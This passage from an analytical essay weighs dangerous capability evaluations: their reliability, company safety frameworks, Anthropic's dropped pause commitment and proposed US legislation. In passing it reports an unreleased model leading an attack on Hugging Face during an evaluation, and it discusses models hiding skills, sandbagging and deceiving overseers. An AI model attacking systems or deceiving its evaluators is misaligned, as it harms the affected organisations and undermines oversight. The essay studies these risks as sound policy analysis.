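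People can act on forecasts before a dangerous model exists, but experts disagree widely and are not always consistent. In a 2023 survey cited by Coefficient Giving, machine learning experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2048, but the same chance of being able to do every job only by 2120, although a system that could do every task could presumably do every job. The better forecasts of AI capabilities tend to extrapolate from test scores, as Cotra did with time horizons. Relying on forecasts would therefore make any single evaluation less important, but forecasters would still need evaluations.

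A general halt is the most serious alternative to relying on these evaluations, because people can stop training bigger models without measuring any. In his answer to Cotra's 2023 survey, Nate Soares wanted hard limits on capabilities immediately, but he could imagine evaluations helping to set sensible limits and check whether developers were obeying them. A ban on models above some level of ability would require evaluations, though a ban on large training runs could work without them. People would also need some evidence to decide when to end a halt, though evidence about alignment might matter more by then.

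How much a test is worth depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a test misses a share *m* of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If the precaution costs *C* and prevents a harm of *H*, the average cost per model of following the test is

0.2 × (1 − *m*) × *C* + 0.2 × *m* × *H* + 0.8 × 0.1 × *C*.

The alternatives are to take the precaution for every model, which costs *C*, or for none, which costs 0.2 × *H* on average. These invented figures show how bad the test can be before the better of those alternatives beats it:

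| Cost of the precaution | Harm it prevents | Best policy without a test | Share of dangerous models the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Always take it | 40% |
| 10 | 1,000 | Always take it | 3.6% |
| 500 | 1,000 | Never take it | 60% |

When a precaution imposes little burden and the harm it guards against is enormous, a developer should take it for every powerful model unless the test is extremely reliable. A filter that blocks questions about growing viruses is probably one such precaution. When a precaution is very burdensome, as a halt would be, even a poor test can be worth following, because otherwise people may do nothing. The argument that decisions need evaluations is therefore strongest for the most burdensome precautions, which companies are least willing to take.

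### Whether the tests are good enough

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think evaluations are useful but should not be the main way to ensure that AI is safe. Their paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists ten assumptions behind safety claims based on evaluations. Three concern existing models: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, their proxy tasks are valid, and they have drawn out the model's full ability. The other seven concern future models.

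Developers want warning before they train a dangerous model, so they look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that should appear first. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. But the warning may come too late. If a developer tests its models every six months, a precursor could appear just after one round of tests and the dangerous ability four months later. The developer would then have a dangerous model for two months before it tested again. Both abilities might also appear together, if the same improvement in training produces them. Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists for predicting how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

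If each of the seven assumptions about future models independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven were true. Barnett and Thiergart think some of them are feasible to justify, such as the assumption that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, provided developers report it honestly. They think others have no rigorous justification at present, including the assumption that precursors always come first.

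Misaligned systems are a harder problem for evaluators than human attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart accept that training a model on worked examples might bring out skills it was hiding, but nobody has examples of a kind of security flaw that humans have never found. A language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that no expert has thought to test for. And an evaluation after training may come too late if the model can cause harm inside the company. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face during a capability evaluation, which supports this last worry.

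In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose a different burden of proof. Developers would publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if a test revealed too much danger, or if the experts found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to consider the assumptions very likely to be true. Applied strictly now, this rule would probably stop much of the work at the leading companies, because Barnett and Thiergart consider many of the assumptions unjustifiable. Their proposal is therefore close to a general halt, with evaluations as one of the conditions for ending it.

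#### What a funder and a developer concede

Coefficient Giving has paid for several tests that government institutes used on new models before release, and it is still worried that evaluations aren't ready for the job. It names three problems:

- existing tests are too easy or leave out important risks;
- researchers don't understand how capabilities relate to one another, or how they will change as people improve a model after training;
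- outside evaluators have limited access to models, and tighter security will make access harder.

Coefficient Giving particularly wants tests that can "rule in" a danger, meaning a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that take human experts up to several days, did not meet this standard because it didn't test whether a model could discover the most valuable kinds of unknown flaw. Coefficient Giving wrote this when OpenAI's o3 was a leading model. The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger, and the Hugging Face attack is enough to show, without a better benchmark, that AI agents can break into a real company.

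Biological risk is still in what Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing is not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A test that takes longer than the interval between models can still improve understanding, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release its newest model.

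#### Whether companies' conclusions follow from their results

Even a well-run test doesn't support a company's conclusion if the company never says what result would have changed its mind. AI Lab Watch's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review written after OpenAI released its o1 model, complained that OpenAI's framework described risk levels in general terms without defining them by particular tests. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a risk level OpenAI reported followed from its test scores. The review also criticised Meta for very poor elicitation and for leaving out some of its methods and results. Amazon seemed to be doing nothing at the time, but it has since tested a model for weapons risks using criteria it fixed in advance.

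Danger thresholds are hard to set partly because an attack takes a mixture of skills. The speaker in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* describes trying to decide what combined levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability would be dangerous. The attempt became "a big mess", and the team felt it couldn't defend its thresholds. After months of work, the team switched to four new evaluations, which the speaker thought solved only some of the problems.

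Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, found similar problems in the frameworks themselves. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who could make the final decision.

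Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promised, not what companies did or how good the promised tests were, and they used a standard they knew no AI company could easily meet. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that the companies are only 18% as safe as an airline. SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks, for the company G42. But vague promises are a problem under any standard. A draft of xAI's framework had specific thresholds, and the hacking scores of its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted them.

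#### The evaluators' replies

Evaluators don't usually claim that their tests can prove a model safe. Barnes told Filan that METR wanted to be able to tell people what a measurement would rule out, what might still worry them, and which assumptions they needed to make. This is close to what Barnett and Thiergart ask for. The disagreement is mainly about what should happen when the assumptions are weak.

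Companies can also act when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it took the precautions anyway. This makes a crude test more useful, because the test only has to identify models that are clearly harmless. The company will sometimes take precautions with a harmless model, which is easy to accept if the precaution is a filter but much harder if it is a halt. The reply therefore works best where the precautions impose little burden.

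Many of the other faults look fixable. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out that when companies publish their methods, outsiders can check them and suggest improvements, and other companies can adopt them, though some details would be dangerous to publish. Better reporting would greatly strengthen claims about amateurs with chatbots, but it would help much less with claims about a misaligned system that can use abilities its evaluators never found.

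### Whether anyone acts on a positive result

Soares agreed that knowing what AI can do is probably necessary, but he doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do after finding dangerous capabilities. He expected developers either to continue despite the danger, perhaps after training away the warning signs, or to realise how much trouble they were in and slow down drastically. He thought evaluations might also give people a false sense of security in the meantime.

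Companies have taken some precautions in response to evaluations. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. These include classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that the cost to the company was reasonable. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Soares's objection. But Anthropic could keep selling the models and training better ones, so it didn't have to choose between the precaution and its business. OpenAI faced a clearer trade-off over the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and staff let the evaluation continue despite a security alert.

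#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The original policy included a more demanding promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

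The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also admits that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

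This reasoning is partly sound, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But every leading developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, no company's promise to pause will bind it when a pause is needed. Anthropic accepts that the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

The weakness of the tests also contributed to the change. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds weakened that case (Anthropic, 2026). The other reasons were that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND assessment that the strictest level of security, designed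 to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

#### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A company can evidently declare that it has reached a threshold before any test shows that a particular model has crossed it, which is an exception to the claim that safety decisions must wait for a measurement.

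Anthropic's judgement still depended partly on evaluations, because people estimate the overall rate of progress largely from test scores, as METR did when it assessed the company. Anthropic seems to have used the trend instead of a decisive result, which is sensible when the decisive result might arrive too late.

The practical consequences were limited. For this threshold, the February version of the policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, close monitoring of AI development inside the company, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It does not commit the company to a halt. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 8, which makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one version.

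### Evaluations in the three US proposals

If companies won't take the most expensive precautions alone, a government could make all of them do so. In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding government safety standards, with mandatory and independent evaluations (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would require a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

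| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

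The FRONTIER Act has changed since Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Its original requirements included independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and it would have overridden new state laws on the same subjects, according to an analysis in Policy Gradients. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

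The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would have models tested before companies use them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's worry about harm inside the company, but not their worry about training. In the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That puts much of the burden of proof on the developer, as *Declare and Justify* recommends.

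The draft also combines evaluations with some alternatives. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. A limit on capability growth needs repeated evaluations, but a limit on inputs such as computing power could work without them. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The Secretary would need some evidence of danger, but an incident like the Hugging Face attack could provide it without a formal test.

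Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, because most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, as METR has estimated for recent years, they would be about 70 times longer by then. The government would need tests for models much more capable than the ones its evaluators can practise on now. Some external auditing may start sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

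These proposals give evaluators a decision-maker who can also stop competitors, which company frameworks mostly lack. But they don't improve the tests, so a regulator that can block a model would face the same ambiguous biology results as Anthropic, and companies would be ready to challenge its conclusions.

### What necessity implies for the label

Even if safety decisions need dangerous capability evaluations, that alone doesn't make the evaluations alignment research. Safety decisions also need work that few people would call alignment research, such as securing data centres. Anthropic's thresholds require better protection against model theft, because a company can't control how people use a model once someone has stolen it.

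The broad definition classifies research by its purpose, so it includes evaluations as well as research on securing model weights. The narrow definition excludes both, however indispensable they are. The need for evaluations in safety decisions justifies funding them, but it is a poor reason to call them alignment research. The term "technical AI governance" better describes their role in these decisions.

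Someone might reply that alignment researchers need evaluations too, because they have to decide which problems to work on first. A researcher considering work on sandbagging would want to know whether current models can sandbag without getting caught. Barnett and Thiergart also say that evaluations contribute to the basic science of AI, such as how training data and model size affect what models can do. If an evaluation finds evidence that models can now deceive their overseers, and ten researchers start working on deception as a result, the evaluation has clearly helped alignment research.

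The reply is strongest for tests of deception and of whether a model can tell it is being tested, since those results bear directly on which alignment methods might work. It is weaker for a virology test, which may show that time is short but gives little information about how to align a model. Too many things are useful to a field for usefulness alone to make something part of it. For example, a fall in computer chip prices could also change what alignment researchers choose to work on, but a survey of those prices would not be alignment research.

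Safety decisions may also come to depend less on capability evaluations as models improve. Once everyone agrees that a model could do serious harm, a developer can't learn whether to trust it by testing its abilities again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says a developer's first argument that its AI won't commit sabotage may rest heavily on what the AI can't do. As it becomes harder to show that the AI lacks these abilities, the developer will probably need monitoring, restrictions on the AI, and evidence that it has no inclination to deceive or sabotage. Barnes similarly told Filan in 2024 that METR was concentrating on capability evaluations because they suited the models of the time, and that it might later turn to evaluations of control or alignment.
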